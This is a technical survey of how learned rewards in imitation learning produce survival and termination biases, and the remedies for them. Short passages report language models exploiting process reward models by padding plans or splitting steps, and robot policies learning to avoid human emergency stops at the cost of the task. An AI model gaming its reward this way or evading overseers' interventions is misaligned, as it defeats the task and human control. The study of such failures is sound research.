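$$L(\pi,r)=J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)-\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi)\big]-\frac{\alpha}{2}S(r).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi)$ is the policy's total divergence from the reference policy over an episode, and $S(r)$ is the sum over the steps of the average squared reward, taken over both the expert's and the learner's behaviour. The bound limits how far the learned policy and reward are from an equilibrium of this game, with $\tau$ and $\alpha$ held fixed. Zhou and colleagues state that it does not bound the ordinary imitation gap, which is the expert's return minus the learner's.

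The definitions do allow a conversion. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and an episode has $T$ steps, the ordinary gap is at most the penalised gap plus

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E)+\frac{\alpha T}{2}.$$

For 10 steps, four actions, a uniform reference policy and $\tau=\alpha=0.1$, this allowance can be as large as 1.9, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. More practice and demonstrations do not reduce it. Reducing $\tau$ and $\alpha$ does, but the required number of episodes contains terms proportional to $1/(\tau\epsilon)$ and $1/(\alpha\epsilon)$. To guarantee an ordinary gap of order $\epsilon$ this way, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ have to shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$, which brings the number of episodes back to order $1/\epsilon^2$. The number of demonstrations also returns to order $1/\epsilon^2$, consistent with the lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved for experts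 who randomise.

A good reference policy partly reduces this requirement. If the designer uses a clone that is already close to the expert, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E)$ is small and $\tau$ can stay larger for the same allowance. The designer must still allow for the reward penalty, so the fast rate is most useful to someone who wants the penalised solution for its own sake, for instance to keep a robot close to a policy that engineers have already tested.

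## Why learned rewards favour longer or shorter episodes

A learned reward can favour the wrong episode length, and plentiful demonstrations and practice do not correct this. In many tasks an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or makes a serious mistake, so the agent's behaviour determines how long the episode lasts. Most imitation-learning code stops adding up rewards at that point, which amounts to giving zero reward for all the time afterwards. If the learned reward before the end is always positive, the learner collects more by keeping the episode going, whatever the expert did. This is called survival bias. If the learned reward is always negative, the learner has the opposite incentive, called termination bias, because ending the episode avoids further penalties.

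A constant reward shows how strong the push can be. A reward of $c$ on each of $L$ steps adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. With $c=0.69$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 6.6 for an episode of 10 steps and 44 for one of 100. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the constant has no effect. Like the corridor's bonus for every move, it changes behaviour only when it stops at the end of the episode and the agent can choose when that happens.

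### Three formulas for the reward

Three formulas are common for turning the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward, and they give these values:

| Formula | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rise with $D$, so they rank individual moves in the same order, but they differ in whether their values fall above or below the zero reward that follows the end of an episode. The formula $-\log(1-D)$, which GAIL commonly uses, is never negative, so, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out, it rewards the learner for staying out of absorbing states however the discriminator classifies its moves.

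The reward $\log D$ is never positive. Suppose the expert keeps a robot hopping indefinitely and the learner has matched it, so that $D$ is one half at every step. The learner then receives about $-0.69$ per step, for a discounted total of about $-69$ at $\gamma=0.99$. If it deliberately falls instead, it receives $\log D$ for that one move and nothing afterwards. Falling is therefore better unless the discriminator gives the fall a $D$ below $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

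AIRL's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, and is zero for every move once the learner matches the expert. But it is still biased early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the learner's clumsy moves. If $D$ is 0.1 for most of them, the learner receives a reward of about −2.2 for each of those moves. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents in this position commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

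### A detour that pays better than the expert's route

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a problem that has the same layout as the corridor, but without the option to wait. The expert goes from A to B and then into the dock. The learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again, and then into the dock.

Going forward in A makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator gives it $D=1/2$. Entering the dock makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so its $D$ is $\tfrac12/(\tfrac12+\tfrac14)=2/3$. The expert never backs up, so that move has $D=0$. Under $-\log(1-D)$ the three moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the first two as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms, which rescales all the rewards equally.) At $\gamma=0.99$ the two routes return

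$$\text{direct: }\ 0.693+\gamma(1.099)=1.78,$$

$$\text{detour: }\ 0.693+0+\gamma^2(0.693)+\gamma^3(1.099)=2.44.$$

The learner prefers the detour. It earns nothing for backing up, but it can then collect the reward for going forward in A a second time, and the short delay barely reduces the reward for docking. The direct route wins only if

$$\frac{0.693}{1.099}<\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma},$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.73. At $\gamma=0.99$, the reward for going forward in A would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for docking.

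*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) cites a related calculation by Jena and colleagues for an idealised discriminator that gives every expert move the same positive reward $R$ and all other moves zero. In the corridor, the expert's route earns $R+\gamma R$. A robot that shuttles between A and B forever earns $R$ on alternate steps, which totals $R/(1-\gamma^2)$. The loop earns more when $\gamma+\gamma^2>1$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.618. Most applications use a discount factor well above that.

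Further training of the discriminator raises the reward for docking, because a learner that keeps looping looks less and less like the expert, but the reward rises far too slowly to solve the problem. In the example, if the learner makes $k$ detours per episode, going forward in A is still half of its moves, so the reward for that move stays at 0.693. Docking becomes rarer, and its reward rises to $\log(k+2)$. Looping forever from B is worth 34.5 at $\gamma=0.99$. Because the docking reward grows only logarithmically, docking would become the better choice only after nearly a quadrillion detours per episode.

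The problem also appears in larger tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people in virtual-reality headsets controlling a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. With $-\log(1-D)$ and zero reward after the episode ended, the learner failed completely despite having 600 full demonstrations. It learned quickly once they replaced that zero with a learned reward.

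### When the bias passes for learning

Survival bias is harder to notice in a task where success depends mostly on surviving. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a discriminator fixed at 0.5, so each step earned a reward of 0.693 whatever the robot did. The policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, without any demonstrations. It outperformed behavioural cloning, although the cloned policy learned only from thinned-out demonstrations.

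Researchers often scale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On Hopper, an algorithm can get a substantial score on this scale without using the expert's demonstrations.

Wang's results seem at first to contradict the worry about survival bias. Wang trained GAIL with five expert trajectories on six simulated tasks and compared eight reward formulas. These are the results for the three common ones, on a scale where 1 is about the expert's level:

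| Task | Can end early? | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The never-negative formula did well on every task, and Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought, while the opposite bias is much more common. But this pattern may reflect the choice of tasks. The formula hardly matters where episodes have a fixed length. In the other four tasks, an episode ends if the robot falls over, so rewards that encourage survival help, while rewards that encourage stopping are disastrous. Wang's set has no counterpart to the robot-arm tasks, in which the aim is to finish as soon as possible. The results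 therefore show only that survival bias rarely hurts on popular benchmarks.

The sign of the reward does not fully explain these results. Wang also tried $e^D$, which is always at least 1, and it failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang suspects that giving obviously wrong moves a reward of at least 1 spoils early training. The results also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the either-sign formula did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3.

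*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, tests this more cleanly with two tasks in which only the episode's length matters. Both are based on the three-state example. The agent can alternate between two states until a limit of ten steps, or leave early for a terminal state. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of 1, so the expert stays until the limit. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives −1, so the expert leaves as soon as it can.

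Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. Anyone who tested only one task would have concluded that some implementations work and others don't, but which ones seemed to work would have depended on the task. A shortage of data can't explain the failures. Each run lasted 500,000 steps and had 500,000 expert steps to learn from, and the expert makes only one real decision, whether to leave.

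The way training code handles the end of an episode can distort behaviour even in methods without a discriminator. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes robot policies to need fewer emergency stops by a human supervisor. It adds a correction to the reward behind an existing policy. When the training code treated each stop as a true end, with no value afterwards, the policy learned to avoid stops even with the correction set to zero, because losing all later reward outweighed everything else. It avoided stops at the expense of the task, and its success rate collapsed. The paper therefore recommends ending the recording at a stop but still counting the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

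### What the end of an episode gives away

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues learned rewards from people's comparisons of short video clips. They removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because the rules for ending an episode carried information about the task. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, the learner can infer that falling matters, even if no human has expressed a preference about it. They wanted human feedback to be the learner's only guide, so they replaced those endings with penalties that the learner had to discover from the comparisons. In Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game from the learner.

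Their method has another reason to avoid variable lengths. They model the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$\frac{\exp\sum_t r^1_t}{\exp\sum_t r^1_t+\exp\sum_t r^2_t},$$

where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the learned rewards at step $t$ of each clip. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward multiplies each exponential by the same factor, and the probability does not change. Comparisons of equal clips therefore cannot determine the level of the reward, or even whether it is positive or negative. Christiano and colleagues accordingly shift the learned rewards to have an average of zero. This choice is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but it could decide the agent's behaviour when they don't.

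Freire and colleagues observed the second case when they ran an implementation of this preference method on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, where every state has the same reward and all clips of equal length are therefore tied. The method learned nothing from the comparisons, and the reward stayed at its random starting values throughout training. Some runs reached the expert's level by luck, while others did no better than chance.

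When an episode ends can give an agent enough information to solve a benchmark. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent that gets any constant positive reward will learn to balance the pole. In MountainCar, the agent drives out of a valley and the episode ends at the summit, so any constant negative reward will lead it to try to reach the summit. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, reward learning in both tasks therefore only requires learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. A learned reward that does well on these tasks may contain no other information about the goal.

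Removing the bias from an algorithm does not remove this clue. An unbiased algorithm still has to learn whether the reward should be positive or negative, but it can do so from very few demonstrations. It can then perform well because of when episodes end, even if it has learned little else about the task. The library's developers therefore recommend testing only with fixed-length episodes, and by default their code blocks GAIL, AIRL and the preference method from training on variable-length ones. *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduces the library, says that variable lengths have confounded earlier evaluations. The documentation allows exceptions when the ending reveals little about the task. For example, if a robot hand must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over, knowing that it should stay upright leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved.

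A similar problem occurs in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset, but the cause is different. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline algorithms can produce good policies even when the rewards are zero everywhere or are the negatives of the true ones. These algorithms are pessimistic about behaviour that the dataset does not cover, so they stay close to the behaviour it contains. If that behaviour is good, the results are good almost regardless of the reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) likewise found that zero or constant rewards barely reduce performance on many popular offline benchmarks, although they reduced it significantly in a set of maze tasks with random goals.

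In the offline case, training a policy with zero reward reveals the problem. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives two reference scores for every task, one from such a policy and one from a policy trained with the true reward. A learned reward deserves credit only if it beats the zero-reward score. For a task whose episodes can end early, the natural equivalent of this control would be to train one policy with a constant reward of 1 and another with −1, and to report the better score. Kostrikov and colleagues in effect ran half of that control on Hopper when they used a constant discriminator.

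### Do language models have the same bias?

A language model's policy also determines the length of its episodes, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains. During reinforcement learning, each response is an episode, and it ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. Longer responses are not always a sign of bias, because they also give the model more room to reason and correct itself.

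One way to check whether a length effect has the same cause as survival bias is to imagine adding a small constant to every reward. If the model receives a reward at each step and training adds them up, longer responses gain more from the constant, just as longer episodes do. If the model receives one score for the whole response, all responses gain equally and the model's preferred length doesn't change.

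The closest parallel is in work on process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up these scores in the usual way makes training collapse almost from the start. The range of possible totals grows with the number of steps, so a model can raise its total by producing more of whatever scores well. In one of their training examples, a model writes three steps of planning and then six steps of a flawed solution. The planning steps earn 2.71 in total and the solution steps reduce this to 2.54, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan. Models trained on such sums learned to plan without solving the problem.

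As in the earlier explanation, the rewards accumulate and the time after the response counts as zero. The sum favours extra planning steps, and the zero makes stopping better than attempting a solution that is likely to lose points. Here, however, the rewards can be positive or negative. The model exploits a particular kind of step that scores well, so the problem comes from a mistake in the scores as well as from how training combines them. To fix this, Cheng and colleagues judge a response by its worst step instead of its total reward.

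Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, describe a length effect in a reward that nobody designed step by step. The implicit reward of a response $y$ to a question $x$ measures how much likelier the response is under a trained model $p$ than under a reference model $q$:

$$\beta\big[\log p(y|x)-\log q(y|x)\big]=\beta\sum_i\big[\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})-\log q(y_i|x,y_{<i})\big].$$

The sum has one term for each token (a word or part of a word), and $y_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before the $i$-th. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem. In every solution, the running total tended to rise as tokens were added, and longer solutions tended to have higher final totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones in such tasks, so the total is a poor way to judge which answer is correct.

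This rise is to be expected when the trained model wrote the response. The expected value of each term is then a KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, and a KL divergence is never negative. A single token can lower the total, but on average each one raises it, much as each step does under $-\log(1-D)$. However, Yang and colleagues tested how finished answers to a single problem were ranked, which does not show that a model trained on this reward would write longer answers.

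Length effects can also arise when the reward is not summed over steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average correctness of the steps and the rest to the overall verdict. Models responded by splitting easy operations into many small steps. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 0.75, but splitting each correct step into three raises it to 0.9 without fixing the error. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and models responded by putting whole solutions into a single step, which earned a perfect step score if the reward model approved it. Adding a constant to every step's score would raise the average by the same amount regardless of the response's length, so these models were exploiting the averaging and not the zero at the end.

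*How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write instructions for practical tasks, giving each response a single reward based mainly on a pass-or-fail judgement. Without an added reward for keeping to a reference length, one model's answers averaged 149 tokens instead of 97, and its benchmark score was 67 instead of 49. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity. Since each response received one reward regardless of length, the cause of the extra length must lie in what the judgement favoured.

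If people comparing whole answers tend to choose the longer one, a reward model fitted to their choices will give longer answers higher scores. This preference would have a different cause from survival bias. It would come from the data, so it would remain even if training assigned the right value to the time after the answer ends.

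## Correcting the reward for how episodes end

Survival bias and termination bias arise because a learned reward stops at the end of an episode and a fixed zero takes its place. A designer can replace that zero, change the rewards that come before it, or keep episodes from ending early.

### Learning what the end is worth

In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues replace the zero with a learned reward. If an episode ends after step $T$, the return from the last move becomes

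$$r(s_T,a_T)+\gamma r_A+\gamma^2 r_A+\gamma^3 r_A+\cdots,$$

where $r_A$ is the learned reward for each step in the absorbing state $s_a$.

To let the discriminator recognise and score $s_a$, the algorithm adds one number to the description of every state. This number is 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0, and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm also extends every episode that reached a terminal state, the expert's as well as the learner's, with one step from $s_a$ to itself. If the expert finishes quickly and the learner takes longer, this step makes up a larger share of the expert's data than of the learner's, so the discriminator gives it a high score, which encourages the learner to finish. If only the learner's episodes end, as when a robot falls, the step gets a low score, which discourages falling.

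In the corridor, suppose again that the expert goes straight to the dock and the learner makes one detour. With the extra step, the expert's episode has three steps and the learner's has five. Going forward in A is one third of the expert's steps and two fifths of the learner's, so $D=5/11$. Entering the dock and staying there are each one third of the expert's steps and one fifth of the learner's, so $D=5/8$ for both. Under $-\log(1-D)$, the formula that previously favored the detour, the rewards are 0.61 for going forward in A and 0.98 for entering the dock and for every step spent there. At $\gamma=0.99$, the return is now 97.7 for the direct route and 96.4 for the detour.

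The same holds for any reward that rises with $D$. Once the time in the absorbing state counts, every policy's occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $c$ be the reward at $D=1/2$. The expert's return exceeds the learner's by

$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)\,r=\sum_{s,a}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)(r-c).$$

Subtracting $c$ changes nothing because the two sets of occupancies have the same total. With the best discriminator, $r$ is above $c$ exactly where the expert's occupancy is higher, so no term in the sum is negative and the learner can never outscore the expert. If the time after the end does not count, the totals differ, and a term equal to $c$ times the difference in discounted length appears. That term is the bias. (The algorithm adds one absorbing step per episode instead of the full discounted number, so the argument applies to it only approximately.)

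The robot-arm tasks fit this account. The arm failed completely without the learned reward and succeeded quickly with it, even though the 600 human demonstrations were noisy and possibly suboptimal.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a large comparison of design choices, found the explicit absorbing state crucial wherever episodes vary in length. Without it, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas on those tasks, which suggests, according to the paper, that reward bias drove the learning more than imitation did. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. This supports the suspicion that survival bias explains why the never-negative formula succeeded in Wang's tests. The choice of formula still mattered after the correction, with AIRL's doing best with demonstrations from trained agents and $-\log(1-D)$ doing best with human ones.

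### One absorbing state for every ending

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that a single absorbing state cannot distinguish success from failure. In GoToDoor, one of their tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The agent enters the same absorbing state whichever door it opens, so only its final move can show whether it succeeded.

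The reward for that move may be too small to make the agent choose the right door. Suppose the wrong door is two steps away and the red one ten, and the agent earns 0.5 for each step on the way and 1 for each step in the absorbing state. Taking the nearer door gets the agent to the higher reward eight steps sooner, which is worth about 4. Under $-\log(1-D)$, the reward for the wrong final move cannot be less than zero, so the reward for the right one has to be slightly more than 4 to make up for this, which requires $D$ above 0.98.

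The objection is therefore about the strength of the signal. By the argument about occupancies, the best possible discriminator would still favour the expert's door, but a partly trained one may not. An obvious fix is to keep some description of the final state in the absorbing state, instead of making the absorbing state all zeros, so that the reward after a success can differ from the reward after a failure.

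Jena and colleagues' own remedy leaves the zero in place and uses AIRL's formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. They compared the options on five tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. Empty and DoorKey end early only when the agent reaches the goal. The others can also end in failure: GoToDoor at the wrong door, RedBlueDoors when the agent opens the blue door before the red one, and DistShift when it touches lava. These are the success rates over 60 trials, 20 for each of three random seeds:

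| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant, $\log 0.5$ | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a learned absorbing reward, the agent opened the red door about as often as if it had picked one of the four doors at random, as the objection predicts. But Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which trained on fresh experience instead of a replay buffer, so the table's results are not a test of the original algorithm. The neutral formula also beat $\log D$ by only two or three trials out of 60 on GoToDoor.

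### Does a reward of either sign remove the bias?

Jena and colleagues support the neutral formula with a proof about an idealised discriminator that gives $R$ for the expert's action and $-R$ for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn $R$, or it can alternate forever between a wrong step and a right step that undoes it. They show that the loop always earns less than finishing.

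The proof depends on a wrong step costing exactly what a right step earns. If it costs a fraction $e$ of that, the loop is worth

$$R\,(-e+\gamma-e\gamma^2+\gamma^3-\cdots)=R\,\frac{\gamma-e}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which exceeds $R$ whenever $e<\gamma+\gamma^2-1$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is 0.97, so looping pays if the penalty falls short by slightly more than 3%. The formula is symmetric around $D=1/2$, but a real discriminator's outputs need not be. If $D$ is 0.9 for right moves and 0.15 for wrong ones, the rewards are 2.20 and −1.73, and the penalty is only 79% of the gain.

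A discriminator that keeps training gives better protection than the idealised one, because it responds to the loop. Let $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ be the occupancies of the expert and the learner before the end, each rescaled to sum to 1, and let $M_E$ and $M_\pi$ be the totals before rescaling. The best discriminator makes the neutral reward equal to $\log(d_E/d_\pi)$, so the two returns are

$$M_E\,\mathrm{KL}(d_E\,\|\,d_\pi)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad -M_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E)\ \le\ 0.$$

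The expert's behaviour scores at least as well as the learner's, however long either episode is. In the corridor, backing up has $D=0$, so the penalty for it is unlimited. A network with a limit on steep gradients will give a milder penalty, which discourages backing up less in practice.

Early termination also persists under the second formula because the learner's return is negative as long as it differs from the expert, and ending the episode early can limit that loss. In Jena and colleagues' idealised setting, a learner that picks the expert's action with probability $q$ earns $(2q-1)R$ per step on average, so it loses reward with each step when $q$ is below one half. Their argument against termination bias considers only an agent that copies the expert perfectly until its last move. In 2018, however, Kostrikov and colleagues saw early termination in agents that were still beginners,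 so they added a learned absorbing reward to AIRL's formula in their own tests.

The neutral formula does worse on locomotion tasks than on MiniGrid. It scored near zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d with five expert trajectories, and Wang found that it still failed on all three with twenty. A robot that cannot yet walk falls over almost at once, so ending the episode early is probably the easiest thing for it to learn, whereas a MiniGrid agent first has to find a door or a patch of lava.

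*Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) combines imitation rewards with the task's own rewards, and subtracts a value from the imitation rewards so that they can be positive or negative. The paper found that always-positive imitation rewards made training unstable and usually unsuccessful, and warns that they may lead an agent to walk around the goal without reaching it. One version subtracts $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, which makes the reward zero at $D=1/2$. An early learner with $D=0.1$ then gets −0.59 per step, so this version can also encourage quitting. The other version subtracts the average imitation reward in each batch. The average step then gets zero however poor the learner is, which removes the overall push toward longer or shorter episodes. The agent still has an incentive to quit from situations that are worse than average.

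### Giving the end a fixed value

The absorbing reward $r_A$ is the same at every step, so the infinite sum in Discriminator-Actor-Critic has a closed form, $\gamma r_A/(1-\gamma)$. Kostrikov and colleagues tried using it directly and found training much less stable. This is probably because the closed form multiplies $r_A$ by 99 when $\gamma=0.99$, so a discriminator update that changes the absorbing reward by 0.1 makes the return from the last move jump by about 10.

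Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) build on IQ-Learn in *LS-IQ*, making the closed form workable by fixing the reward. They show that when IQ-Learn penalises large squared rewards on both the expert's and the learner's data, its search over Q-functions becomes a regression that fits $Q$ as though every expert step earned a fixed $r_{\max}$ and every learner step a fixed $r_{\min}$. In one test, these are 2 and −2.

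Let $\nu$ be 1 if a move ends the episode and 0 otherwise. IQ-Learn computes the reward as

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-(1-\nu)\,\gamma\,E[V(s')],$$

which sets the value after the end to zero. LS-IQ uses

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,E\!\left[(1-\nu)V(s')+\nu\,\frac{r_A}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $r_A$ is $r_{\max}$ if the expert's episode ended and $r_{\min}$ if the learner's did. With $\gamma=0.99$, the regression target for a learner's fatal move is −2 under IQ-Learn's rule and $-2+0.99\times(-200)=-200$ under LS-IQ's. A poor learner that stays alive can expect a return far below −2, so under the first rule a fall is an escape.

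Al-Hafez and colleagues saw this happen on Humanoid, a simulated walking task. When they removed only their treatment of episode endings, fatal moves had average Q-values between −2 and −6, and some runs never learned to walk. In those failed runs, all other moves had an average Q-value close to or below that of fatal moves, so falling looked no worse than going on. With the treatment in place, the Q-values of fatal moves went to −200 and the agent learned the task.

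They also built a toy problem in which a point mass has to reach a green area and the episode ends if it enters a red one. The expert never enters the red area. An agent with IQ-Learn's rule did not reach the green area consistently, but an agent with LS-IQ's rule did.

Across six simulated locomotion tasks, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, IQ-Learn, SQIL and one other method. It is harder to say how much its handling of episode endings contributed, since LS-IQ also gives all expert steps a fixed target Q-value, which improved performance significantly. One version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated Atlas robot, where falls are common, and Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect reward bias. But they tested the handling of endings on Humanoid, because Hopper and Walker2d were too easy to show its effect.

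The rule treats the learner's endings as bad and the expert's as good, even when both reach the same goal. For a final move that both make, the regression settles on

$$200\times\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi},$$

which is zero once the learner matches the expert. Before that, the fit has to average targets of 200 and −200 for moves that may look very similar.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into difficulty with those targets in *RAPID*, where they trained a drone planner to fly through obstacles at about 7 metres per second, with episodes that end at the goal or in a collision. With $r_{\max}=2$, training was unstable because the agent received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. They reset $r_{\max}$ to 0 by hand and kept $r_{\min}$ at −2. In their densest test forest, with the goal 60 metres ahead, the resulting planner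 flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 for their version of LS-IQ. That version also estimated the value of the end from the learned Q-function rather than the closed form, so the comparison does not show which of the two changes helped.

### Making every reward negative

Coherent soft imitation learning, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a cloned policy $\pi$ and a uniform policy $p$ and uses the reward

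$$r(s,a)=\alpha\,[\log\pi(a|s)-\log p(a|s)],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. The reward is positive for actions the demonstrations favour and negative for those they avoid. In unfamiliar states the design makes $\pi$ revert to $p$, so the reward there is zero. A robot arm could therefore collect reward indefinitely by behaving like the expert without ever finishing the job. The remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every step, so that no step earns more than zero.

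With $k$ discrete actions and $\alpha=1$, the largest possible reward is $\log k$, and subtracting it leaves $\log\pi(a|s)$, which is Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for a soft-optimal expert. The reward in an unfamiliar state falls from zero to $-\log k$ per step, or $-1.39$ with four actions. With continuous actions, $\log\pi(a|s)$ can be positive because a probability density can exceed 1. Watson and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reward by setting a minimum for the policy's variance. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the largest reward found in the demonstrations and clips any rewards that are still positive.

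Designers can also add such a constant unintentionally. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that are penalized for departing from a uniform policy. This penalty equals the usual entropy bonus minus $\log k$ per step. If episodes can end, the $\log k$ accumulates only while the agent survives and becomes a "living cost". The entropy bonus alone has the opposite effect, which is why the soft-optimal corridor robot with zero reward stayed out of the dock.

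A negative shift suits tasks in which an episode ends early only on success and finishing faster is better. Scherer and colleagues' six simulated manipulation tasks are of this kind. The researchers used the shifted reward to improve π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. Its success rate rose from 14% to 92% at threading, from 78% to 98% at a coffee task and from 84% to 96% at fitting a nut on a peg. It barely changed on a long assembly task, where it stayed below 30%.

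The same experiments show that the sign of the reward cannot explain these gains. One comparison method started from the same pretrained policies and demonstrations but received a reward of −1 per step until it succeeded. It had the same incentive to finish quickly, yet its median final success rate was 0% on the threading task and 5% on the coffee task. It also lacked a penalty for straying from the cloned policy, which may account for part of the difference. In these tasks, the learned reward evidently contained much more information than its sign, which is enough to solve MountainCar.

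The shift is the wrong choice for a robot that has to keep walking because, like $\log D$, it makes falling on purpose attractive. It is also risky in tasks that can end in either success or failure. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) trained agents with a negative reward that contained no information from the expert. The agents learned to solve grid worlds that end only at the goal, but not one that also had lava.

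### Keeping episodes the same length

The imitation library's developers recommend testing with fixed-length episodes, so that the sign of the reward doesn't matter. A companion library, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common tasks. In its version of CartPole, the episode continues after the pole falls, and the learner gets no termination signal.

Fixed-length episodes also hide what an episode's ending reveals about the task, so the learner has to work out from the demonstrations alone that falling is bad or that the summit is the goal. Learning a reward for the absorbing state leaves that information available for every algorithm to exploit, as the imitation library's documentation points out. Fixed lengths test reward learning more fairly, but an engineer who knows when a task has succeeded may not want to discard that knowledge.

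Running every episode to its full length also reduces practice, because the learner keeps collecting steps after the outcome is settled. If a walking robot falls at step 20 of a 1,000-step episode and cannot get up, 98% of the data from that episode show it lying on the ground. On real hardware, the robot could spend that time trying again.

If episodes have a fixed length, the demonstrations also have to cover the time after the agent reaches the goal. Dsouza notes that it is unclear what the agent should do then. If the expert's recordings stop at the goal, someone has to fill in the remaining steps. Filling them with a standing-still state amounts to adding an absorbing state and letting the discriminator score it, so fixing the episode length becomes nearly the same as the absorbing-state remedy.

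A time limit can also reintroduce a value of zero after the episode ends. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* explains that the state where a time limit stops an episode is not terminal, because the process could have continued and the agent does not know about the limit. Training code should therefore still include the estimated value of the steps that would have followed. With a steady reward of 0.69 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, that value is 69. If the code records zero instead, it will give the same state very different values depending on when the time limit stops the episode.

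### Does any remedy leave the meaning of an ending open?

Scherer and colleagues' negative shift (2026) treats the end of an episode as a success, whereas *Arrive and Survive* (2026) treats it as a failure. Agents in the second method learn to reach goals by estimating which states are likely to follow an action. When an episode ends in a crash, the data contain only the states before the crash. A standard estimate of these states' relative frequencies does not account for their smaller number, so risky actions look too good. The paper corrects the estimate for the lost time, using only the signal that the episode ended. This improved both survival and goal-reaching in its tests, but in the threading task the same correction would count every success as a loss of future time.

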